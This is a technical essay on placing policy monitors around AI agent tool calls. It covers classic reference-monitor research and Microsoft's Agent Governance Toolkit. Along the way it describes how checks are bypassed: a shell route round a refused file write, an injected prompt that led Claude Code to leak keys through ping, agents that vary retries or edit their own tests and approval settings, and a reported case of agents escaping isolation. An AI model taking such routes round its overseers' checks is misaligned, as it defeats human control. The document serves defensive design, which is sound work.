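# In-process monitors and external mediators for AI agent tool calls

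## What a reference monitor is, and where one can sit around an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. A tool call is output that directs the software to take an action, such as reading a file, running a shell command, querying a database or sending an email. Operators want to forbid some of these actions, so many agent products check tool calls against a policy before running them. The check can run inside the agent's own software or in a separate component that the action must pass through on its way out. An inside check adds little overhead and uses the same descriptions of actions as the agent's software, but an outside check is harder to tamper with or avoid. Computer security has had terms for this choice since the early 1970s, and recent work on agents borrows most of them.

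### The 1972 requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on why this was not yet safe. Operating systems at the time limited the damage from accidents and buggy programs reasonably well, but they offered almost no defence against what the panel called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get round the controls.

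The panel built its plan on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every security-relevant action against a policy before the action happens. Users and their programs make references to files, devices and other programs, and the monitor compares each reference with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for a working version:

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the monitor, its verdicts are worth nothing.
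- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to analysis.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases.

The usual modern terms are tamper resistance, which means that the monitored program cannot change the monitor's code, state or policy, and complete mediation, which means that no relevant action can happen without passing the check. The requirement that the monitor be small is now given as advice to keep the trusted computing base small, where the trusted computing base is all the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold.

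Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it failed the size requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

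Anderson's other example is more relevant to agents. He accepted that designers could build an adequate check into a database query program on similar hardware, if the check covered every reference to the data and users could only submit queries. He still worried that the program's developers might plant trap doors. An agent whose only tools look up orders and draft replies is roughly in the position of those users, but an agent with a shell is not, because it can write and run programs.

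### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some sales records and mail the summary to a colleague. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To read a file, it outputs a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then requests the next step.

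That application is the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops. On a developer's laptop, the harness typically runs as a process, which is a running program with its own address space, a region of memory that the hardware keeps other programs from corrupting. The harness can inspect the request before acting on it, and a check placed there is an in-process monitor.

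Many harnesses also run hooks, which are programs or functions that the harness starts at fixed points, such as before each tool call. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses two kinds of hook to stop coding agents from declaring outdated software packages. The coding agent Claude Code runs a hook as an external program with its own address space. OpenCode, another coding agent, loads a plugin, which in *YUL*'s design calls the same external program.

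The harness may carry out the call itself or pass it to a tool server. The common format for passing it on is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data. According to MCP's *Overview* (2026) of its transports, a local server can run as a subprocess that the client launches, and remote servers receive messages over HTTP. An operator can place a tool gateway, a server that forwards, changes or refuses each call, between the harness and the tool server. Under MCP's *Streamable HTTP* specification, selected fields of each request are copied into HTTP headers so that a gateway can inspect them without parsing the whole message.

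A local action goes through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. An ordinary process opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which transfers control to the kernel. The kernel then carries out the request or refuses it. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, point out that this forced transfer is a natural point for a reference monitor to act. If the harness runs in a virtual machine, a software-made computer with its own kernel, traffic crosses one more boundary when it leaves the virtual machine for the network.

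| Place | Where the check runs | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | In the harness's process | Tool names, arguments and, if needed, the conversation |
| Hook program | In a process that the harness starts | Whatever the harness hands over, such as the tool name and arguments |
| Tool gateway | On a separate server | Calls to the tools behind that gateway |
| Kernel | In the operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made |
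| Virtual machine's network boundary | In a proxy on the way out | Connections and, if the proxy can decrypt them, requests |

Some calls skip this path entirely because Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers, as it does for web search, web fetching and one kind of code execution. The application usually learns of such a call after it has finished. A harness can leave these tools switched off, but it usually can't refuse an individual call.

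### The semantic gap

The right-hand column of the table matters because policies are about things like customers, secrets and colleagues, but a monitor in some of these places receives only file paths and network addresses. This difference between the events a monitor can observe and the events its policy is about is called the semantic gap. For example, a monitor in the harness receives an email as a call to a mail tool with a recipient and a body, while a monitor in the kernel receives it as a connection to some address followed by a stream of bytes, usually encrypted.

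Schneider and colleagues identify two drawbacks of putting the monitor in a separate address space. The mechanism that invokes the monitor limits which events a policy can refer to, and every check takes time because the processor must switch contexts and copy data. To reduce both problems, they favour writing the check into the monitored program itself.

A gateway can log the calls that pass through it, but that log alone does not show what the user asked for or what the agent did with tools that the gateway does not serve. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that servers should not read the whole conversation, and the full history stays with the host application.

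Checks in the harness miss things too. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the harness receives one shell command with a file name in it, and the script's later actions never appear as tool calls. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to checks in agent frameworks. Its own monitor sits at the file and network boundary of a small virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all produce the same kinds of event. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that such confinement covers paths that call checks may miss, but works only as precisely as the policy can be translated into the requests and objects found at that boundary.

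### Deciding and enforcing

One component can decide whether an action may go ahead while another enforces the decision. Anderson listed the authorization mechanism and the controlled execution of programs as separate requirements. In Claude Code, the YUL hook decides to block a call and exits with status 2. The harness enforces that decision by returning the hook's message to the model instead of running the call. If a bug made the harness skip hooks for one tool, YUL could not block calls to that tool.

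Enforcement is also still in-process when the policy server runs on another machine but the harness has to call it and follow its answer. The harness therefore remains part of the trusted computing base. Keeping the rules on a separate server does improve tamper resistance if the agent can't alter them there.

To make enforcement external, something outside the harness has to close the other routes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes ways to do this for a separate gate, from weakest to strongest. A developer can place the gate at the single point where an agent framework invokes its tools. A source-code scanner can flag calls that bypass the gate, but it misses calls chosen at run time and calls inside third-party libraries. In the strongest arrangement, the kernel blocks the tool process from every network destination except the gate, so all of its network traffic has to go through the gate.

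Claims of complete mediation usually rest on an assumption about deployment. *Causality Laundering* (2026), for example, presents an MCP proxy in a separate process and claims all three classical properties for it, provided that no other path to the tools exists. An agent with a shell and its own copy of the credentials would have another path. Builders can also miscount the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the gateway in an operating-system kernel, first claimed 123 paths and 100% mediation, but withdrew the claim after a later test listed 59 paths from agent to system, of which the gateway mediated 43.

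Trusted computing bases also differ considerably in size. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what agents may do, includes in its base its own managers, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system and the person who approves actions. Hempel and colleagues include the host, the isolation layer and the monitor, but not the agent or its model. They also distinguish confinement, which ensures that effects leave only when the monitor releases them, from authorization, which determines which effects to release. By default, a language model decides cases that the written policy does not settle. Injected text might lead that model to approve a harmful effect, but it cannot let effects bypass the monitor.

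That separation only partly addresses a concern in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that a model acting as monitor might refuse unauthorized access 99% of the time and leave an attacker the other 1%. The concern remains because an email released by mistake cannot be recalled. Rules written into the agent's prompt are weaker still. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they meet none of Anderson's requirements.

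### Three threats

The mildest threat is an agent that makes a mistake, such as misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder or emailing the wrong person. Nobody is trying to defeat the check, so a check in the harness may well be enough if it covers that kind of mistake. But in experiments on three coding agents, Li and colleagues found that access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through the shell. An agent that is only trying to finish its task could take that route.

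An agent can also follow instructions that an attacker has placed in a web page, document or code file, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The agent then uses its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code followed a prompt hidden in a code file, read sensitive data such as API keys, and then ran the network command ping. The data reached the attacker through the lookup of the server's name. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let ping run without it. Moving the same list of permitted commands into a separate process would not have helped. A network check would have stopped the leak only if it covered name lookups.

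Code that the agent starts is harder to contain. A build script or downloaded package commonly runs with the harness's own privileges and makes no tool calls. Schneider and colleagues discuss an older example, the Melissa and Love Bug email viruses, in which a mail program ran a script hidden in a message and gave it all the recipient's privileges. The kernel had no chance to intervene. Such code can also attack the monitor. Separate address spaces protect a running hook's memory, but not the settings file that lists which hooks the harness runs, if the user's account can write to that file. To withstand this code, a check must sit where the user's account cannot change it and must control the routes the code can use.

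The three categories here also cover a model with aims of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted whether manipulation, error or misalignment causes a forbidden action. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. An agent that tries to defeat a check can write hostile code, so the check has to withstand that code.

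### A policy that depends on history

A rule might forbid an agent from sending anything outside the organisation after it has read a secret file. A monitor can enforce this rule with one bit of memory. It sets the bit at the first secret read and refuses every outside send from then on. Schneider and colleagues call such stored information about earlier events "security state".

The rule is deliberately crude. It blocks a harmless message about lunch as well as a leaked password, because it applies whether or not the message contains anything from the file. A finer rule would forbid only messages that depend on the secret. But Schneider and colleagues show that a monitor watching one run and stopping it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens within finitely many steps and no later event can repair it. The crude rule is a safety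 property, but the finer one isn't, because judging whether a message depends on the secret also requires knowing what the agent would have sent in other runs, had the secret been different.

Enforcing even the crude rule takes more than storing the one bit. The monitor must detect both the read and the send, which may happen in different places. For example, a script might open the file, and a mail tool behind a gateway might send the message. If the monitor misses the read, it will let the send through. Someone must also define "secret" and "outside" in terms the monitor can test, such as file paths and network addresses. The bit needs the same protection from tampering as the rule itself.

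## SASI and Janus: two early systems, one inside the program and one outside

*SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) uses an even cruder version of that rule, which forbids a program to send any message once it has read any file. The SASI tool enforced the rule by adding the check to the program's own code. Three years earlier, a group at Berkeley had built Janus, which left the program unchanged and checked its system calls from a separate process. Each design had problems that the other avoided, and an agent harness can have both sets of problems.

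### Two costs of a separate monitor

SASI was a response to two drawbacks of keeping the monitor in its own address space. Switching to the monitor and back takes time, and policies can refer only to certain events. Erlingsson and Schneider called these the performance cost and the expressiveness cost.

A separate monitor can run when a program makes a system call, but not when one function simply calls another. For example, a web browser may have a policy on how helper programs use the browser's own resources. If a helper can use those resources without a system call, a monitor that runs only on system calls can't enforce the policy.

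The slowdown matters less for agents. Janus and a successor added 15 to 30 microseconds to opening a file on an early-2000s laptop, whereas an agent often waits seconds for the model's next reply. Limited expressiveness remains a problem. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, assumes that nobody can in general reconstruct a program's exact data flow from its system calls. To be safe, it may attribute more information flow to a command than took place, so it can block harmless actions.

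### Writing the rule into the program

A SASI policy is a security automaton: a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each event. If the rule gives no next state, the program halts. The no-send policy needs two states. The program begins in "start", where it may do anything, and moves to "noSnd" when it reads a file. In "noSnd", a send has no next state, so the program halts if it tries one, and every other event leaves the state unchanged.

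SASI's rewriter merged this automaton into Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, before the program ran. In principle it put a complete copy of the automaton in front of every instruction. It then settled whatever tests it could in advance. An addition is neither a file read nor a send, so the copy in front of it shrank to nothing. In front of a file read, the copy shrank to a change of state, and in front of a send it shrank to a test. The result amounted to this:

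```
state = 1                        (inserted)
read a byte from the file
...
if state is not 0, halt          (inserted)
write a byte to the network
```

The events here are calls to named Java methods, so the policy's author can write directly about files and network connections, or about objects that exist only inside the application. But the author has to list every relevant method. The published example lists only one method for reading, which returns a single byte. Java's file class can also read a block of bytes at a time, and a program that did so would never leave the "start" state. The example was only an illustration, but a harness that checks calls to its file-reading tool and not to its file-searching tool has the same gap.

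For a more realistic test, Erlingsson and Schneider rebuilt the Java 1.1 security manager, the component that checked what downloaded programs could do. They found no statistical difference in overhead between their version and Sun's. Sun fixed where its checks ran, so moving one required a new release of Java, whereas a SASI user could edit the policy. Hooks in agent harnesses are more like Sun's design, since the harness's developers decide where the hooks run.

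A second version of SASI worked on Intel x86 assembly code. Erlingsson and Schneider timed it with only the memory-protection policy that SASI needed for its own safety, and compared it with MiSFIT, a specialised tool that enforced only that policy. The figures are multiples of the unmodified program's running time.

| Benchmark | SASI | MiSFIT |
|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction hotlist | 3.643 | 2.378 |
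| Logical log-structured disk | 1.654 | 1.576 |
| MD5 message digest | 1.363 | 1.331 |

The page-eviction program took more than three and a half times as long as before because it uses memory heavily and a check ran at each indirect memory access. SASI came close to the specialised tool on the other two programs. Erlingsson and Schneider did not time a monitor in a separate address space on the same programs, so these results do not establish that an inlined monitor slows programs less.

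Erlingsson and Schneider thought that neither SASI prototype could become a practical tool. One difficulty was that x86 code does not mark where functions begin or which calls are function calls. Anyone writing a policy had to recognise these from instruction patterns, which was awkward and error-prone. So even a monitor inside the program had a semantic gap, because the compiler had discarded the names that the policy referred to. Java bytecode keeps class and method names, and they chose it for their next version. The point where a harness dispatches tool calls is likewise a good place for a check, because each call arrives with a tool name and structured arguments.

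### Keeping the inserted check intact

An inlined monitor shares an address space with the program that it is supposed to restrain. Erlingsson and Schneider listed three things that the program must be unable to do:

- change the variables that hold the monitor's state or that its tests use;
- get round the inserted code, for example by jumping past it;
- modify its own code or cause other code to run, for example by loading a library while running.

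The x86 version of SASI met these obligations by inserting code before each write, jump, call or return to check that the target address was permitted. Erlingsson and Schneider gave an informal proof that these checks are enough. The first instruction to subvert the monitor would have to be a write, jump, call or return, so a check would come immediately before it. Nothing would have subverted the monitor by then, so the check would have run and stopped the instruction.

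The proof relies on the compiler, gcc, to produce code that does not modify itself and jumps only to places gcc has labelled. SASI also skipped the checks on one common kind of memory reference because gcc kept those references valid. Skipping them saved time but added to the trusted computing base, and Erlingsson and Schneider called this a questionable trade-off.

In the Java version, type safety provided most of the protection for SASI's variables and code. Before a Java program runs, a verifier confirms that the program uses each value only in ways the value's type permits. The names and types of SASI's variables prevented a verified program from referring to them. The program also could not jump into SASI's code, because Java allows jumps only to labelled instructions and the inserted code had no labels. The verifier examines the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.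 But SASI still had to forbid two ordinary features of Java: loading new classes at run time, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts by name.

### Janus

Web browsers in the 1990s passed downloaded documents to helper programs such as ghostscript, which displayed PostScript files. PostScript is a full programming language, and a malicious document could make older versions of ghostscript read or write the user's files. This is much like indirect prompt injection. In both, an attacker's document steers a legitimate program that has the user's privileges. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, thought it unrealistic to rewrite every helper securely, as ghostscript alone had more than 60,000 lines of code. Instead, they treated the helpers as untrusted and restricted their access to the operating system.

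Janus's designers assumed that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted. They therefore let the program change its own memory freely, including its own code. Because the program could also overwrite a monitor in that memory, Janus ran as a separate process.

Janus used a tracing facility that the Solaris operating system provided for debuggers. When the helper made one of the chosen system calls, Solaris suspended the helper and woke Janus, which examined the arguments and either let the call continue or aborted it. Janus refused any call that the policy did not explicitly allow. The program had about 2,100 lines. It worked with existing helpers, and Hempel and colleagues give a similar reason for monitoring agents from outside: checks in an agent framework require a custom or modified harness.

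Goldberg and colleagues found no significant slowdown in ghostscript or in a video player. Both were favourable cases because they spend most of their time computing and make few system calls. When a Unix program opens a file or a network connection, it receives a descriptor, a number it then uses for reading and writing. Janus also saved time by checking the opening but not later uses of the descriptor.

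That shortcut suits a policy about which files a program may open, but not the no-send policy. A program could open a network connection, then open and read a file, and then send the contents over the existing connection. To stop this, Janus would have to either intercept every write, which would cause many more context switches, or refuse to open files while a connection was open.

### Garfinkel's five classes of difficulty

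By 2003 the Berkeley design had changed so that a small kernel module intercepted the calls and a policy program in an ordinary process decided whether to allow them. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel described five classes of problems that he and others had met over several rewrites.

One class of error comes from copying the operating system's behaviour incorrectly. Some policies depended on the type of connection a descriptor referred to, so Janus kept its own record of the types. A program could falsify that record by closing one connection and duplicating another onto the same descriptor number, because Janus did not track duplication. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later.

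File paths caused similar mistakes. What a path refers to depends on links, on the current directory and sometimes on which process uses it. Garfinkel's remedy was to call the kernel's own path-resolving function instead of imitating it. Agent harnesses now imitate the kernel again. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a guard that resolves each path and rejects any that leads outside the project folder, including through a link. Such a guard is correct only if it resolves every path the same way the kernel does.

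Monitors can also miss indirect paths to a resource. A program that isn't allowed to open files can still create one by crashing, because the kernel may write its memory to disk. It can also receive an open file from another process, or get a system service to fetch data for it. Another example is the file write in the experiments by Li and colleagues, which went through the shell after a file tool had refused it.

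Races occur because the kernel carries out a request slightly after the monitor checks it. In the meantime, another process may change what the request refers to, for example by replacing an approved file with a link to a forbidden one. Checks in a harness can have the same problem if the agent has started a background process that can alter the files.

Garfinkel's fourth class is incorrectly subsetting a complex interface, which means allowing some operations and forbidding others without foreseeing how they combine. He illustrated it with a series of failed attempts to stop attacks that use links:

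- Janus could forbid programs to create links to restricted files, but a program could rename a link that already existed.
- It could forbid creating and renaming links, but a program could rename the directory that contained one.
- It could refuse to open links at all, but the option for this covered only the last part of a path, and any earlier part might be a link.

He concluded that subsetting alone could not be a general solution. Lists of permitted shell commands have the same weakness, as the leak through ping showed.

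The remaining class is the side effects of denying a system call. Some servers start with full privileges and then make a system call to give them up. If a sandbox denies that call and the server doesn't check whether it succeeded, the server keeps running with full privileges. Garfinkel quickly found several common FreeBSD servers that behaved this way. On Solaris, a denied call returned an error code that made some programs retry forever, so Janus killed a program after 100 identical denials in a row.

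Agents retry too. Sharma and colleagues explain that after a hook blocks a call, the model can send a corrected one. This is useful if the agent made an honest mistake, but the hook's message may also prompt it to look for a way around the block. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* checks for runs of identical calls, much as Janus did, but that would not catch an agent that varies its attempts.

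None of these attacks accesses the monitor's memory. A separate address space protected Janus from tampering but did not ensure that Janus's decisions were correct or that every relevant action reached it.

### Other places to intercept a call

Programs usually make system calls through wrapper functions in a shared library. Jain and Sekar's *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (2000) compared the places where these calls can be checked. Replacing the wrappers is easy and very efficient, but a hostile program can skip them and issue the processor instruction itself. Intercepting calls in the kernel prevents this and is also fast, but a mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, and only an administrator can install such code.

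Jain and Sekar chose a separate monitoring process, like the original Janus, and tested it on busier programs. The extra context switches slowed the archiving program tar by 5 to 10% and a web server under heavy load by 35%. According to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), many operating systems now support sandboxing in the kernel instead, partly to avoid the pitfalls that Garfinkel described.

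Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, changed what the monitor does. Janus filtered calls, in the sense that it said yes or no and the program's own call then went ahead. Ostia delegates them:

1. A kernel module blocks every call that would open a file or connection directly.
2. A library inside the program turns the blocked call into a message to a trusted process.
3. The trusted process checks the policy, opens the file itself and passes the descriptor back.

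Most races disappear, because the process that checks the request also carries it out, using its own copy of the arguments. The trusted process must still open files carefully, as any Unix program must. The library doesn't have to be trusted, even though it sits in the program's memory, because the kernel still blocks the calls of a program that skips it.

Delegation also moved code out of the kernel. Ostia's kernel module had about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for Janus's. Ostia was slower per call, taking 31 microseconds to open a file, compared with 20 for Janus and 4 with no sandbox. Building a small program from source took 24.5% longer under Ostia and 8.1% longer under Janus, but both slowed a web server by less than 1%.

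Janus slowed down greatly when many processes ran at once, because a single monitor handled all their requests. A million file openings took 21 seconds from one process and 376 seconds when 100 processes shared the work. Ostia gave each process its own trusted helper process and took between 31 and 33 seconds however many processes shared the work. A tool gateway that holds the credentials and makes calls for the agent is a delegating design like Ostia, but it could become a bottleneck as Janus's monitor did.

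Researchers have remained interested in checks inside the process because they are fast. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examines two recent tools, zpoline and lazypoline, that replace a program's system-call instructions with jumps to a monitor in the same address space. Both tools missed calls. They rely on an environment variable to load the monitor into each new program, so a program started with an empty environment runs without it. Gómez Moreno and colleagues first found this problem by accident, in their own test suite. Even when the monitor loads, it misses earlier calls, and the simple command ls makes more than 100 of them.

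K23 combines mechanisms inside and outside the program. A trial run with harmless inputs records where the program's system-call instructions are. In real use, a separate tracing process intercepts every system call from the program's first instruction until the monitor has loaded. The monitor then replaces the recorded instructions, and a Linux feature called Syscall User Dispatch catches calls from anywhere else, including code the program generates later. K23 also stops the program if it tries to switch that feature off.

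On web servers and databases, K23 kept about 98% of normal performance, while Syscall User Dispatch alone kept 57%. But K23 does not protect the monitor's own variables. Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that another mechanism does, such as processor features that restrict access to parts of memory. Their results therefore support in-process interception as a fast way to catch calls, but do not show that it can withstand a hostile program without such a mechanism.

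### The harness as an interpreter

A language model has less power over its monitor than a compiled program does. SASI had to guard against instructions that overwrite the monitor's variables, but a model has no such instructions. It returns text, which the harness uses to determine what to do. The harness therefore resembles an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one at a time.

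Schneider and colleagues observed that an interpreter can make all the checks that hardware or a kernel makes, as well as checks that depend on the application's present and past states. Harnesses already make such state-dependent checks. For example, the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* refuses to edit a file that the agent has not read in the current session, a rule that would be hard to enforce from system calls alone.

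The comparison no longer holds when the agent runs code. An interpreter carries out every instruction of its program, but a harness that starts a script hands it to the operating system and takes no further part in running it. The script usually runs under the same user account as the harness. Many Unix systems let a process trace another process owned by the same user and read or change its memory. Janus used this facility to control its helpers, and a script could use it against the harness unless the system restricts tracing. A script might also kill the harness or edit its files. For such reasons, *Agent-Warden* (2026), which observes agents from inside the Linux kernel, treats the whole agent framework as untrusted.

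SASI's three obligations therefore have different answers for the model's tool calls and for the programs that an agent starts.

| Obligation | Tool calls from the model | Programs that the agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the monitor's state | Keep it in harness memory, where no tool can write | Keep it under another account or on another machine |
| Leave no way round the check | Send every tool through one checked point | Control files and network access at the kernel or a similar boundary |
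| Prevent new or altered code | Give the model no tool that changes plugins, hooks or settings | Make the harness's code and settings read-only to the agent's account |

A harness must protect the state it uses to enforce a policy. Suppose it enforces the no-send policy with a variable in its memory. A request from the model cannot clear that variable. But if the harness saves its session to a file in the project folder, the agent may be able to clear the variable with its ordinary editing tool. Rules in the prompt fail this requirement outright because, as Li and colleagues point out, injected text can override them.

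*Leaving no way around the checks.* SASI's rewriter processed the whole program automatically, so new code got checks too. Harness developers mostly place their checks by hand. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compared 35 releases of a harness while keeping the model the same, harness code changes much faster than models are retrained, and an update can change which tools are available. A check that covers every tool in one release may therefore miss a tool in the next. Sending all tool calls through a single dispatch point reduces this risk, but doesn't cover what scripts do once they are running.

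Preventing new code is the obligation that current harness design makes hardest to meet. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, in which tools, sandboxes and even the execution loop are plugins. The harness can unload a plugin and load a revised one while running, which is close to the dynamic loading that SASI had to forbid in Java. An agent that can write the plugin, or the configuration that selects it, can replace its own monitor without attacking any memory.

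Coding agents already write parts of their own harness code and configuration, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). Fu and colleagues argue that an agent that changes a harness needs stricter control than one that repairs ordinary code. In their process, the agent tries each change in an isolated environment, verifies it with regression tests and refers risky changes to a person. Those tests protect the monitor only if the agent cannot edit them. In an example from *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, an agent first changes a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the tool's approval step.

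## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: policy checks in the agent's own process

Many developers build a harness on a framework that supplies the agent loop and dispatches the tool calls, such as LangChain, CrewAI or Microsoft's Agent Framework. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of libraries that add a policy check to such frameworks. In the simplest installation, the agent's program imports the toolkit, so the check runs in the harness's own process. The check can use whatever the harness has recorded about the session, but nothing protects it from other code in that process.

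### Attaching to a framework

A framework's extension points are hooks, under names such as callbacks, filters or middleware. On Microsoft's Linux and Open Source Blog, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes more than 20 adapters that use these extension points. A tool call then goes through four steps:

1. The model requests a tool, and the framework calls the adapter's function before running anything.
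2. The adapter passes the tool's name and arguments to the toolkit's policy engine.
3. The engine compares them with the loaded rules and allows the call, denies it or requires a person's approval.
4. The framework runs the tool only if the adapter lets the call continue.

The last step depends on the framework, and the pause and cancel functions of some frameworks do not reliably stop a call.

In mosiddi's example, a data-analysis agent may only read, may make at most 100 calls a minute, and needs two people's approval within 30 minutes for any action whose name begins with "delete_". The approval rule matches names, so it would not cover a tool called "remove_user". The engine can also run a classifier that tries to recognise destructive actions however the agent phrases them. Microsoft supplies sample rules, but mosiddi warns that operators must review and adapt them before using them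 in production.

The check can also run in the tool's process instead of the agent's. Microsoft publishes one .NET package that attaches the toolkit to an agent and another that attaches it to an MCP server. A check in the server applies to every client that connects, but it has no access to the agent's earlier calls to other tools.

### The Agent Control Specification

Each framework has its own extension points, so a company that uses several frameworks has to write the same rule for each one. To avoid this, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026. A developer writes a manifest, a configuration file that names the policies and sets where in the agent's loop each one runs. The host, Microsoft's term for the program that runs the agent (here, the harness), can call ACS at eight interception points.

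| Interception point | What a policy can examine there |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The configuration and environment before the agent begins |
| `input` | The user's input before it reaches the model |
| `pre_model_call` | The full context about to go to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response before the host acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments before the tool runs |
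| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result before it enters the model's context |
| `output` | The final response before it leaves the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | Conditions at the end of the session, for logging and audit |

At each point, the host passes ACS a snapshot, which is a structured record of the session so far. ACS turns it into a policy input with up to five parts:

- the name of the interception point;
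- the policy target, such as the arguments of a tool call;
- the snapshot itself;
- annotations, which are results from classifiers, language models or other services that ran before the policy;
- details of the tool, including its security labels and its clearance, the most sensitive data it may receive.

The toolkit's policy returns one of five verdicts, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*. "Allow" lets the host proceed, and "warn" also lets it proceed but has it record or show a warning. "Deny" requires the host to block the action. "Escalate" sends the action to an approval system, or blocks it if there isn't one. "Transform" supplies a changed version, such as a message with a password removed, for the host to use instead.

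In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. The manifest describes a tool named `send_email` and attaches one policy to `pre_tool_call`. The policy is written in Rego, a language for access rules, and checks the recipient's address. When the agent tries to email an outside address, the host sends ACS a snapshot containing the tool's name and arguments, and ACS returns "deny". A Python host and a Node host get the same verdict from the same manifest because both load the same compiled core.

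The rule in this example needs no history. A tool gateway that received the call could apply the same rule, but a network firewall usually could not, because of the semantic gap. The example code returns a verdict but doesn't enforce it, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* leaves enforcement to the host.

Most policy decisions are also made in the host's process. The core is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and the Python, Node and .NET packages load it as a native library. Rust doesn't protect the core if other code in the process overwrites the core's memory or replaces the function that calls it. Rego policies also need a separate program, OPA. According to Microsoft's *agt-policies*, the runtime finds OPA through the host's search path or an environment variable. Anyone who can change those settings may be able to substitute another program.

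### What the host supplies, and what it could get wrong

Microsoft gives the example of a token for the messaging service Slack. An agent can safely use it to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can distinguish the two cases if it also takes account of what the agent has read, but not if it only checks whether the token permits posting.

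With ACS, the rule against sending anything outside after reading a secret would work roughly as follows. When a file tool returns a secret document, the host labels the result "confidential". The host includes that label in the snapshot for each later call that depends on the document, or for every later call under the crude version of the rule. The manifest gives the mail tool a lower clearance, so the policy denies the call because the label exceeds that clearance. ACS stores nothing between calls, so the host has to keep the label and supply it every time.

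The host can supply other facts in the same way, such as the user's role, the agent's earlier calls, the number of calls it has left, or whether a person has approved this message. None of these normally appears in network traffic. A firewall could block the mail server for the whole session, but without information from the host it could not let through only approved emails.

The verdict therefore depends on what the host reports. If a snapshot omits the secret read or includes an approval that nobody gave, the policy will allow a call that it should deny. Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same verdict, so the same inaccurate snapshot will produce the same mistake every time. ACS denies an action when the policy engine fails, and Microsoft's *agt-policies* package, which builds the snapshots, does so when a budget counter is malformed, but neither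 check detects a well-formed counter with the wrong value.

Such an error can happen without an attacker. If the agent opens the secret file with a script, the host may not attach a label, and the later email goes out with a snapshot that looks clean. Annotations have a similar weakness because ACS gets them through the host's code.

The policy files get better protection. The *agt-policies* package combines the governance files that apply to an agent and puts the resulting Rego rules outside the agent's workspace, where the agent's file tools should not be able to overwrite them before the check. But it finds the original files inside the workspace, so an agent may be able to change the rules for its next session unless those files are read-only.

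### The published measurements

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that one policy evaluation takes under 0.1 milliseconds, and gives this as the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. When several agents exchange messages through the toolkit, each exchange takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of cryptographic checks and the network.

Microsoft (2026) ran most of its latency benchmarks 10,000 times each on a development workstation, using version 2.1.0 of the toolkit. That version predates ACS, so the figure does not cover an ACS policy that runs OPA or waits for a language model's response. Even for simple rules, latency is little reason to prefer an in-process check, since Janus's checks from a separate process also took well under a millisecond. The better argument for checking in the agent's own process is that the host can supply context.

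In a separate test, Microsoft measured how often agents broke the rules, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid requests. With the rules stated in the model's prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios. That matches 12 violations in 45 prompts. With the toolkit enforcing the rules, Microsoft reports a rate of 0.00%.

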